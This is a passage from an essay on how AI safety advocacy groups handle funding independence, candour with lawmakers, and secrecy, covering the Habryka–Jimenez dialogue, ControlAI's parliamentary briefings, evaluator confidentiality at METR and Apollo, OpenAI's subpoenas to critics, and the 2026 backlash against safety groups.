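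Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between companies and auditors, in either direction. They also recommend standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and a government-backed body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes putting accreditation and funding under one institution. This is simpler, but if AI companies or a single donor gained influence over that institution, evaluators would have no other source of accreditation or funding.

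None of these plans covers campaigners or researchers who live on grants, but their donors can give up influence too. A funder could commit ten years of support and give up the right to withdraw it because of a finding. It could also pay into a fund whose managers it doesn't appoint, and ask the fund to publish its reasons for each award. Donors could no longer drop a group whose work turned out to be poor, so the agreement would need to list a few grounds for ending the money, such as fraud or a failure to publish anything. Groups that expect to criticise Anthropic should ask for terms like these before its shareholders become their main source of income.

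## How candid should safety groups be with lawmakers about their aims?

An adviser whose funder can't punish her for her opinions may still choose not to tell a senator what she thinks about AI. If she believes AI could kill everyone but fears that saying so would end the meeting, she may talk about terrorism instead. Lobbying law won't correct the impression she leaves, because it covers who lobbied and how much was spent, but not the reasons for lobbying.

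*Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (Habryka and Jimenez, 2023) is a written dialogue about this problem, published on Oliver Habryka's forum, LessWrong. Olivia Jimenez had spent about half a year at Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and had since moved to Washington. Conjecture had just published a post accusing many people in AI safety of lying about how worried they were. Jimenez had once made a similar complaint, but her time in Washington had made her more sympathetic to people who work with government.

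### Hidden worries and hidden ties

Jimenez had heard second-hand that a congressional office took someone less seriously after they brought up extinction. Other staffers had told her the subject would be poorly received, though they gave no specific evidence. It also takes a long time to explain how AI might take over the world, and longer to connect that to a particular policy. She was often tempted to mention extinction briefly and move on to something easier that was still true, such as terrorists or foreign adversaries misusing AI.

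She thought this was harmful because it gives officials a false idea of what the speaker considers important. Tone can mislead them too. An adviser who talks calmly about balancing innovation and safety does not sound like someone who thinks everybody might die, so officials may support small measures and never consider difficult ones. But Jimenez added that a grave tone sometimes gets people laughed out of the room.

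Habryka sympathised with anyone who struggles to explain extinction risk, since contractors regularly misunderstand his own work. He had much less sympathy for people who hid their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. Several people had told him that its members in Washington were recruiting each other into important policy jobs, asking each other to play down their friendships, and punishing those who talked openly.

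Habryka also criticised Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND. According to Habryka, a senator who had already mentioned apocalyptic risks from AI asked Matheny how likely they were and how soon they might come, and Matheny said he didn't know. Habryka took this as evasion. It is hard to tell from outside, because "I don't know" is also an honest answer to the question of how soon.

Habryka mainly feared an irreparable loss of trust. If officials discovered that a close-knit group with a shared ideology had quietly gained power in government, they wouldn't know who belonged to it, so they might suspect everyone. He compared this to McCarthyism. People caught hiding an alliance also have no easy way to prove they have stopped.

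Habryka thought the danger had grown since the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors and had misused billions of dollars of customers' money. Bankman-Fried had also lobbied hard in Washington, and Habryka couldn't clearly distinguish his methods from those of other effective altruists there. Habryka said the movement had lost its "conspiracy license" after a fraud on that scale, because the public had a good reason to ask who knew whom.

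Jimenez agreed that effective altruists had earned some of the stigma, because they had conflicts of interest involving OpenAI and Anthropic, and many were wealthy and out of touch. But she thought it was wrong to call them selfish, and complained that journalists reported the grounds for suspicion without mentioning how much good the movement had done. She concluded that people should answer honestly when asked about their ties and never ask others to play them down, but need not raise the subject themselves.

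Habryka wanted a stricter rule. He accepted that dissidents could hide from the Soviet authorities, and gay people from a hostile society, because the people they were hiding from would act quite unreasonably. He didn't think it was enough for an adviser to have considered a criticism of her friends and decided it was unfair.

Their rules have different effects on a senator who has never heard of effective altruism and so can't ask about it. An adviser who followed Jimenez's rule wouldn't lie to him, but she could be honest without being candid by leaving out something he would probably want to know.

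Jimenez came to think that policy people often overestimate how much honesty will hurt them. Habryka wanted somebody to publish a detailed account of the network in Washington that named the people in it. It would be hard for him to write it himself because he had promised secrecy to too many people and was afraid of making enemies. A commenter thought that naming people would destroy trust within the field and do little to build trust outside it.

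### The onion test

Another commenter on the dialogue suggested the onion test, a standard Chana Messinger and Andrew Critch proposed in 2022. Under this standard, people may reveal their views in layers, as long as the outer layers give an accurate idea of the inner ones. In the commenter's version, an adviser doesn't have to emphasise her unusual beliefs, but a listener who later learned everything she thought should not be surprised.

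Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone by 2040. She also thinks terrorists might use AI to make a pathogen, though this worries her far less. She asks a senator to support a bill that would make companies test their models for help with biological weapons, and talks only about terrorism. Everything she says is true, but she is not being candid, because she leaves out her greater worry. A month later, one of the senator's aides finds a recorded talk in which she calls terrorism a minor problem beside extinction, and begins to wonder what else she left out.

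She could have passed it by saying this at the start:

> My biggest worry by far is that we lose control of these systems and they kill everyone. I'm happy to explain why. But this bill is about terrorism, and I would support it for that reason alone.

This takes about fifteen seconds, and the senator can decide whether to hear more. The words "by a long way" address Jimenez's point about tone. If the adviser mentions extinction like a disclaimer at the end of an advertisement, an aide could still be surprised by how much she cares about it.

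The last sentence has to be true as well. Suppose the bill also lets a regulator halt the training of any very large model, and the adviser supports it mainly because of that clause. The clause makes little sense as a measure against terrorists, so the senator can't judge it properly without knowing what she is really afraid of. Her private worry matters most when it explains part of the bill he will vote on.

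With the onion test, as with METR's reasonable-person test, the speaker has to imagine the audience. The result also depends on what the listener expects. An aide who assumes that every lobbyist hides something will never be surprised, so an adviser could pass the test by dealing only with cynics. One commenter thought that most people in policy already doubt their opponents' good faith, which would leave little trust to lose. Another had heard Habryka say that people in Washington tolerate broken promises about policy but treat lying about one's affiliations as an offence. Neither commenter offered evidence. Here too, an outsider such as a former congressional aide could check the adviser's judgement by comparing her notes for the meeting with a frank summary of her views.

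### The fellows in Congress

Politico had published an example of an unpleasant surprise three weeks before the dialogue appeared. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical skills and helps them find one- or two-year placements.

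According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), the three senators leading on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a fellow paid by a nonprofit and working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay people to work in government. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict AI companies sooner. They also pointed to the funder's ties to those companies, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* mentioned the funder's early grant to OpenAI.

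The funding was not as hidden as Lazzaro implied by calling the influence covert. Open Philanthropy publishes a database of its grants, and the senators' offices presumably knew who was paying their staff. But a voter who called one of those offices about AI would not have known who paid them, and grants databases don't show whether a fellow expects AI to kill everyone.

Horizon has said that its programme is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it doesn't screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, replied that fellows still shouldn't work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Horizon's answer is also incomplete because a programme that focuses on AI and biotechnology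 will attract people who already worry about them, even if nobody asks for their views. TechCongress, an older fellowship, tries to avoid this. Its founder, Travis Moore, treats it as a warning sign when applicants want to work only on AI.

Two months later the same reporter found AI companies doing something similar. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described six AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed in the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 per cent of the money, and Horizon contributed $150,000. Two of Schumer's three senators now had fellows from both programmes. Congress had closed its own technology office in 1995, and Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thought philanthropy had to fill the gap.

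Congress still has a gap in its knowledge of AI. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026) argues for building independent expertise in Congress to reduce its dependence on industry briefings and fellows. Until that happens, congressional offices will probably keep taking outside help, and fellows can at least tell their colleagues who pays them and what their funders hope to achieve.

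Some effective altruists resented the first report. One, posting in *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship, and EA*, thought it portrayed the movement as extending "shadowy tendrils" into government. Habryka and Jimenez were glad that Politico had covered the subject, although Jimenez wished the people involved had disclosed it first. She also thought the exposure had so far done very little to block anyone's work. If she was right, the fellows had greatly overestimated the danger of being exposed, but she was judging after only a few weeks.

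### Ted Cruz's letter about GovAI

A year later Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate's commerce committee, wrote to the attorney general arguing that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research nonprofit, should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The Act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government or organisation to disclose it. GovAI had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum and lobbied policymakers in Washington. The week he wrote, it was also co-hosting a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute.

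Cruz's argument about who had directed this work was weaker. The Act covers foreign organisations as well as governments, so GovAI's American branch might conceivably count as an agent of its British parent. But he gave no evidence that the British government had told GovAI what to do, and much of his letter was about European censorship. He also wrote that GovAI seemed to focus on "left-wing social policy", on the grounds that it lists unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. GovAI told Reuters it was aware of his request.

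The letter resembles the backlash Habryka had predicted, but concealment didn't cause it. Cruz got his information about GovAI's lobbying from its own annual report. A group that publishes its contacts with officials should expect opponents to read about them, and some will object however the group behaves. GovAI was still better off than if the same facts had come out in a leaked email, because it could not be accused of hiding them.

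This suspicion has since spread. In a July 2026 letter, six members of the House of Representatives asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups that campaign on AI (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). They were mainly concerned about China, but they also asked whether any organisations that lobby on AI infrastructure or chip exports should register as foreign agents. A safety group that has a British parent organisation and takes a position on chip exports would want to be ready to answer that question.

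Domestic groups can face a similar problem. Humans First, a campaign that appeals to supporters of President Trump, grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety and had early funding from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. Conservatives might well support the campaign anyway, but the newspaper could present its origins as odd because readers did not expect them. The story would have been much less interesting if the campaign had explained those origins in its first leaflet.

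### Soares and ControlAI on speaking plainly

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks advisers are wrong to expect ridicule. In a 2025 post, "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger", he argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so an adviser who treats extinction as a serious and widely shared concern is more likely to get a serious response than one who sounds ashamed of worrying about it. Advisers can truthfully add that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have said similar things.

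Soares described a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. They still softened their message, and the boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might wipe out humanity, and that this could begin within three years.

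Jimenez's story about the congressional office and Soares's story about the dinner support opposite conclusions, and neither is strong evidence alone. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, provides better evidence. Since late 2024 its staff have met British parliamentarians one by one, told them directly that AI might cause human extinction, and asked them to support its campaign in public. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reported that one in three agreed. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026), the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries by March 2026, and about half of those it briefed in Britain went on to support its campaign.

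lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, counted 125 British supporters by May 2026, from more than 160 meetings. About three staff did this work, and they began without a single contact in Parliament. lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others and concluded that it was among the fastest in recent British history. They belong to a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, and they disclosed this at the top of the post. Their figures give a more mixed picture once the campaigns are put on the same yearly scale.

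| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Supporters per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all British legislatures | 125 | 16 months | 94 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | 70 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

ControlAI is well ahead of Zero Hour, which lgonza considers the most similar campaign, in recruiting politicians. The People's Pledge recruited faster at Westminster, and the Big Ask, which ended in the Climate Change Act, was faster still. But both had large advantages. Polls already showed 61 per cent of the public in favour of an EU referendum when the People's Pledge began, and the Big Ask had far more staff and asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion. ControlAI was asking politicians to put their names to an idea most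 of them had never heard of.

The statement British MPs signed is milder than what ControlAI wants. It says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority and that superintelligent systems would compromise security. It asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI but not a ban, whereas Miotti's report openly calls for laws prohibiting superintelligence. An MP could sign the British statement without wanting a ban or personally expecting extinction. ControlAI's Canadian statement does call for a prohibition, and more than 30 MPs and senators there have backed it, according to the AI Governance Tracker.

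ControlAI still probably passes the onion test, because its staff explain the danger in the meeting and its larger aim is on its website. Its results are good evidence that talking about extinction doesn't ruin an adviser's chances, at least with British backbenchers since 2024. They don't show that candour works better than reticence, because there was no comparison group of similar MPs who were briefed only about terrorism.

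The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026, MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered the amendment by May. The Fortune article *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) described Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, as leading the campaign in July.

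The timing may have helped ControlAI. Habryka complained that policy specialists had spent about five years telling others not to discuss extinction in public, and he credited the open letters and articles of 2023 with finally moving governments. But he acknowledged that ChatGPT might have made the difference, and Jimenez doubted that anyone could have spoken so loudly before its release without the ridicule people feared.

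### Did ControlAI overstate Dario Amodei's estimate?

Plain speaking also requires campaigners to report other people's beliefs accurately. A commenter on the 2023 dialogue complained about a banner on ControlAI's X account that showed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with the words "There's a one in four chance AI causes human extinction". Amodei had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilisation" at between 10 and 25 per cent. The banner used the top of his range and changed "catastrophically wrong" to "extinction", although a catastrophe on that scale could leave many people alive. The commenter thought "one in six" and "global catastrophe" would have been fairer.

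The commenter also objected to ControlAI's claim that companies could opt out of safety frameworks like Anthropic's if they thought a competitor might beat them. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI, and only after consulting governments. The commenter disclosed that their employer received money from Open Philanthropy.

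Someone who had worked on the campaign defended it. They had heard doubts about the honesty of Conjecture, whose staff had launched ControlAI, before they joined, so they watched for signs of deception. Instead, they found that Miotti and his colleagues kept asking whether their statements were true and whether they believed them. They said people in Washington were much more willing to withhold information or frame it misleadingly. This is useful evidence of the campaign's intentions, but it doesn't make the banner accurate.

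Other people worried that using Amodei's admission as a weapon would discourage company heads from talking about risk. Their critics replied that anyone building a technology this dangerous should be honest about it, regardless of how campaigners use what they say. Amodei does have that duty, but it doesn't entitle ControlAI to change his number. ControlAI could have said, "Anthropic's own chief executive says there may be a one in four chance of catastrophe", which would have been accurate and alarming enough.

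### Quiet work inside ministries

Many safety groups work very differently from ControlAI. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), estimated in 2026 that about 70 per cent of its work is invisible to outsiders. Much of that consists of private memos and letters, each addressed to a single policymaker. He used to prefer an approach he calls the bazooka, in which an adviser delivers an urgent message whether or not the official wants to hear it. He thinks this can work in a parliament with hundreds of members. But in a ministry only three or four people may matter, and they all know each other, so one bad meeting can end a group's access.

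He now recommends starting as a "useful assistant". The adviser finds out what an official is working on that month and helps with it, even if it has little to do with the adviser's main concern. Weeks or months later, the official may ask for advice on something closer to that concern, and by then will trust the adviser enough to listen. Segerie reports that CeSIA used this kind of access to add questions about whistleblower protection and severe risks to a reporting framework that the G7 countries started, in which AI companies publish their answers.

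Segerie makes a good case that, at least in France, the government matters more to AI policy than parliament does. AI companies seem to think the same about Britain. lgonza found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters over five quarters, and about one with ControlAI. Segerie admits that access to ministers can disappear after an election, and that an adviser who never says what she believes risks becoming a sycophant. He measures success partly by how often official documents adopt CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials mostly adopt language they already find acceptable, so a group could score well without changing anyone's mind.

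An adviser can meet an official privately without hiding her aims. The official may need to admit that he doesn't understand a proposal, or that his minister dislikes it, and he won't do so if she is going to publish the conversation. She can keep his words private and still tell him, and anyone else who asks, what she wants. Segerie also started a public call for international "red lines" on AI, so an official who receives a helpful memo from him can easily find out what he wants. The adviser who talked only about terrorism could have concealed just as much at a televised hearing.

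An adviser who helps lawmakers with unrelated issues needs to take particular care, because the help itself can mislead them about her aims. One commenter on the 2023 dialogue thought it was fine to help a senator with a trade agreement to build a relationship, if the adviser thinks the agreement is harmless and doesn't pretend to care about it. If someone asks why she is there, she should say that she wants to stop AI from killing everyone and is happy to be useful in the meantime. The commenter ruled out supporting a harmful policy to gain access.

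Private work also attracts less criticism, even when the aims are public. Another person who works on AI policy in France told Segerie that nothing corrects invisible work, because outsiders can't see it fail. If a clumsy group annoyed the few officials who matter, other groups might lose their access too and never learn why. The same critic doubted that CeSIA had much to do with the policy successes listed at the start of Segerie's post. Segerie replied that he only meant to show that such work exists, and he edited the post to make clear that CeSIA had not been present for most of that work. The critic would not have seen the list if Segerie had put it in a private memo to a minister.

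## When is a safety organisation right to keep things private?

Safety organisations have several reasons to keep information private. An official who admits to an adviser that he doesn't understand a bill has good reason to want that kept confidential. Organisations also withhold research that could help someone do harm, information that AI companies share in confidence, and the names of donors who fear for their jobs. Some also argue that opponents will use anything they publish against them. Each reason covers only some kinds of information, so a group can be right to withhold a test question about pathogens and wrong to withhold its budget, even if it calls both "sensitive".

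### Dangerous information

In a 2011 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard, or infohazard, as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be detailed data, such as the design of a weapon. A general idea can also be hazardous, since a rival who learns that something is possible knows it is worth trying. Drawing attention to public information can be hazardous too. A campaign group's ranked list of the most dangerous scientific papers would reveal no secrets but could save an attacker months of searching. Publishing information can therefore still add risk when it is already on the internet.

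Information can meet Bostrom's definition and still be worth publishing, though. His catalogue includes embarrassing facts, information that helps a competitor, and spoilers. A funder's list of failed grants would also be an infohazard, because it could harm the funder. Bostrom accepted that people might still share too little information even after they had counted all the hazards. A group that calls something an infohazard has said only that disclosure could hurt somebody, so it still has to explain who would be hurt and why that matters more than what readers would learn.

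MIRI adopted one of the field's strictest secrecy policies in November 2018. Nate Soares announced that most of what its researchers discovered would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release it. He worried that insights meant to make AI safe might also help people build powerful AI sooner, and he thought researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to ask at every step whether an idea was safe to share. Two years later MIRI said its main new line of research had largely failed. Nobody can say whether secrecy contributed, because the outsiders who might have noticed a dead end never saw the work. Donors had to rely on their opinion of the staff. MIRI did at least announce both the policy and the failure.

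Apollo Research gives every new project its highest privacy level, and anyone who wants to lower it has to justify doing so. In its guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada), the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to be as open as possible by default, which is closer to Bentham's rule that secrecy is what needs justifying.

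These defaults conflict less than they seem to. Apollo's applies at the start of a project, when nobody knows what the results will be, and a group can publish a finding later but can't take it back once it's public. This reason for privacy is much weaker once the group has its results. Apollo's published norms don't set a date for reconsidering a project's level, and researchers who have moved on have little incentive to spend a week arguing for the release of old work. A review six months after each project ends would help to prevent work from staying private only because it started that way.

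A group also shouldn't decide alone that a risky finding is safe to publish. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five groups independently make the same discovery, which would do harm if it spread, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five keep quiet is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so there is about a 41 per cent chance that at least one publishes. The most optimistic group in effect decides for everyone. Groups would make fewer such mistakes if they discussed the finding first, but giving each a veto would let the most nervous group decide.

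The Canadian guidance lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold: data sets with dangerous contents, ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and test questions that would become useless if companies trained new models on them. An evaluator can still publish a lot about a secret test without revealing the real questions. It can explain how it wrote and checked them, give a harmless invented example, and report how uncertain the score is. In the guidance's example, a model answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly, which gives a likely range of 74 to 89 per cent on similar questions. A rival model that scored 87 might therefore be no better. Governments and other trusted bodies can see more, and the developer can see the weaknesses it needs to fix.

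An organisation can use good reasons for secrecy to hide bad ones. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post that describes itself as partly speculative, considers why AI companies leave some of their safety research unpublished. A company may say that a result would help others build stronger models when it wants that advantage for itself. It may hold back an early finding to avoid a false alarm, or because reporting a problem without a solution would be bad publicity. A safety group whose donors give out of fear could likewise withhold a reassuring result and call it too preliminary to publish. The post suggests that auditors could read companies' unpublished research under a confidentiality agreement. Safety groups could make the same arrangement.

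### What evaluators give up for access

An evaluator that tests unreleased models has to keep the developer's secrets as well as its own. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed (hidden even from most of its own staff). Only the researchers working on an unreleased model know whose it is, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda" even when talking to each other. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR warns them that denials can leak information too. For example, a researcher who says "no" about three companies and "no comment" about a fourth reveals that the fourth is the one involved.

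METR also limits what its staff say about AI companies. They may make specific points that public information supports, for example that a company's safety framework lacks something METR recommends. Except in official statements, they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that no company is close to being able to do a particular task. Competitors could learn a lot from such a remark by someone who had seen unreleased models.

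The public could also learn a lot from this information, which is the main drawback of the arrangement. Suppose a senator's aide asks a METR researcher how close companies are to AI that can do its own research. The researcher may be one of very few people outside the companies who know, but she has to answer from public information. Hashim and Irwin quote a related complaint from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A friend at Anthropic had told him, based on inside information, that AI would beat humans at AI research within nine months. Patel said that if people at the company really believed this, they should publish the evidence. An evaluator who had seen the same evidence could probably have said no more than Patel's friend did.

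In return for this secrecy, the public gets a judgement from someone other than the developer. This is fair only if the evaluator can report serious dangers, so it should refuse any contract that stops it from telling a regulator about one or from saying publicly that it has done so. Many secrets about a new model also need to be kept only for a time. Once the company has released the model, the evaluator has no need to hide when it had access or what it ran out of time to test.

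METR's levels also cover its funding, its policy work and its relationships with AI companies, where the need for access is a much weaker reason for secrecy. A company might refuse to share a model with people who would disclose details about it, but it has no obvious reason to care whether METR names a foundation that funds it. Donors or officials may have other reasons for wanting privacy, which METR would have to weigh separately. METR could help readers judge how much is at stake by publishing the share of its income that comes from unnamed donors, since they might reasonably object to 40 per cent even if few would object to 2.

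### The right to associate in private

Because of what happened to civil rights campaigners, American law protects some donors and members from exposure. In 1956 Alabama's attorney general tried to expel the NAACP, the country's leading civil rights organisation, for not registering as an out-of-state corporation. A state court ordered it to hand over its records, including the names and addresses of all its members in Alabama. The NAACP produced most of the records and was willing to identify its officers and employees, but refused to name ordinary members. The court fined it $100,000.

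In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the NAACP did not have to give the state its membership list. The Court accepted evidence that members whose names had become public had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence. It also found that Alabama didn't need the names for its stated purpose of learning whether the NAACP was doing business in the state. The right to withhold names had limits, and the Court distinguished an earlier case in which it had let New York demand the membership list of the Ku Klux Klan, a group known for violence and intimidation.

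*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) extended this protection to the large donors of charities. California required charities raising money in the state to give its attorney general Schedule B, the list of major donors they already sent to the IRS. California promised to keep the lists confidential but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online. A conservative foundation and a Christian legal group sued, with support from the American Civil Liberties Union among others. The trial court found that the state's investigators hardly ever used the lists.

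The Supreme Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a state must fit a demand like this closely to its purpose, and that California was collecting sensitive information from tens of thousands of charities to investigate a few. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the majority had freed every charity from the rule without requiring any of them to show, as the NAACP had, that its donors were in danger.

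Both rulings limit what a government may compel, so they offer little support to a group deciding what to publish voluntarily. The Court has also upheld laws that make campaigns name their donors, because voters benefit from knowing who is trying to persuade them. It allows exceptions for small parties whose supporters would probably face harassment. A safety group may therefore have the right to hide a $5 million donor without having a good reason to do so. The NAACP's conduct is a better guide than the legal doctrine. The organisation was willing to name its leaders, but it protected ordinary members who had evidence that exposure would harm them.

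### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A private company involved in a lawsuit can also demand a group's records through a subpoena, which has a court's authority behind it. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, all as part of its litigation with Elon Musk, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One of them, Encode, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments against OpenAI's plan to restructure itself as a more conventional business.

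After Nathan Calvin complained in public, Jason Kwon posted the nine requests OpenAI had made, which thezvi reprinted in an article very hostile to the company. Six concern Musk, people or organisations that OpenAI thought he might be working with, or a bid to buy OpenAI in February 2025. The other three are much broader. They cover all of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates; every document about OpenAI's governance; and all documents and communications about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI".

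Kwon called the subpoena routine. He said that Encode had entered the case without fully disclosing its funding, and that the subpoena's use of "all" was standard language that lawyers on each side negotiate down. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Calvin had acknowledged in his original complaint that OpenAI might have been acting in good faith if it had asked only about Encode's funders and any contact with Musk. Calvin also said that Encode had objected to handing over its private communications and that OpenAI never answered the objection. Kwon said that the lawyers' exchanges had been civil and that most of OpenAI's questions went unanswered.

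The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had an even weaker connection to the case. Its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, said it had taken no part in the lawsuit. He said the subpoena in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office, former OpenAI employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reported that insurers then refused to cover the organisation.

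Even OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, objected to the subpoenas. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He agreed that Musk was out to get the company but didn't want OpenAI to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

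Kwon is probably right that lawyers often start with broad demands. A large company can expect to negotiate them down, but a group with one employee has to find a lawyer before it can start negotiating. Meeting the demand for Johnston's contacts could also have harmed other people, such as a former employee who had privately described problems at OpenAI, and nobody at The Midas Project had the right to accept that risk on her behalf.

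The question about funders is different. Encode doesn't say how much each of its institutional funders gave, and Kwon used that omission to suggest that someone might be funding it secretly. One of those funders, the Future of Life Institute, received $10 million from Musk in 2015, which may explain why OpenAI's lawyers named it in two of their requests. If Encode had published what each institution gave and when, it could have referred OpenAI to those figures and refused everything else, and Kwon would have had much less to question.

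### The backlash of autumn 2026

Opponents can also use what a group publishes willingly. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, argued on X that public distrust of AI was manufactured. According to Fortune (2025), he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture and has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or a moratorium. She traced much of their money to a few donors associated with effective altruism, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, and put the total at more than $1 billion. By autumn 2026 her total had risen to nearly $3 billion.

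Weiss-Blatt's map is useful because it shows that a few donors pay for much of the field, but the total is much less useful. Fortune describes the earlier figure as money for efforts to "study or mitigate" the risk, so it includes both grants to scientists who study how models work and grants to lobby for a moratorium. The sum also combines grants from different years and from donors who did not act together. To show that anyone manufactured public distrust, Sacks would need the amount spent on persuading the public and some evidence that the spending worked. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish their grants, which makes maps like this much easier to draw.

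The criticism grew much louder in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could destroy humanity. Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared the field to what it calls the censorship industry. It attacked METR because its chief executive has argued for open borders and because it works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government.

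These attacks vary in quality. Crozier writes about the money behind groups that call themselves independent, which also worries critics who want stricter evaluation of AI, such as Joe Bak-Coleman. But the immigration views of METR's chief executive don't affect the quality of its tests. A group that publishes its ties has to accept both kinds of criticism, and it can answer weak criticism more easily if readers can look up the facts.

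In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools to help collect over 10,000 tweets through keyword searches and picked out dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", and another criticised METR. Each of them spiked right after Coxon resigned. Johnston concluded that accounts tied to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House had produced or amplified much of the criticism. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, and Alliance for the Future, which doesn't disclose its donors. He conceded that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism, and that some of the busiest critics had no known ties to industry.

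Johnston has an obvious interest in this conclusion. He founded the Midas Project, which campaigns against some of the companies involved, and OpenAI had subpoenaed it a year earlier. The group refuses direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors and from their leaders, but that doesn't make him neutral. He also chose accounts because they promoted the criticism, so he can show that many of them had industry ties but not what share of all the criticism came from industry. A sudden spike would also be expected after a resignation that drew 173 million views, even if nobody had coordinated anything.

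One of the groups he named may also be weaker than it looks on X. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* doubted that Innovation Council's promised $100 million campaign had materialised, and noted that it had missed the primaries. A spokesperson for Innovation Council Action replied that earlier reports of its spending were accurate and had never concerned the super PAC Transformer was asking about.

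### Is one-sided openness disarmament?

Some people in AI safety think they would be foolish to reveal more than their opponents do. They argue that the AI industry has more money and better lawyers, so a safety group that publishes its donors and plans is like a country that disarms while its neighbour stays armed.

The other side isn't always hiding more, though the comparison assumes it is. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found in April 2026 that Public First Action, a safety group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top issue, had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to super PACs. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, named every donor to its super PAC, but also funded a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who had openly given $500,000 on the safety side, told Transformer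 that Public First Action's arrangement "seems pretty standard". Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so its criticism of a safety group is hard to dismiss as an industry attack.

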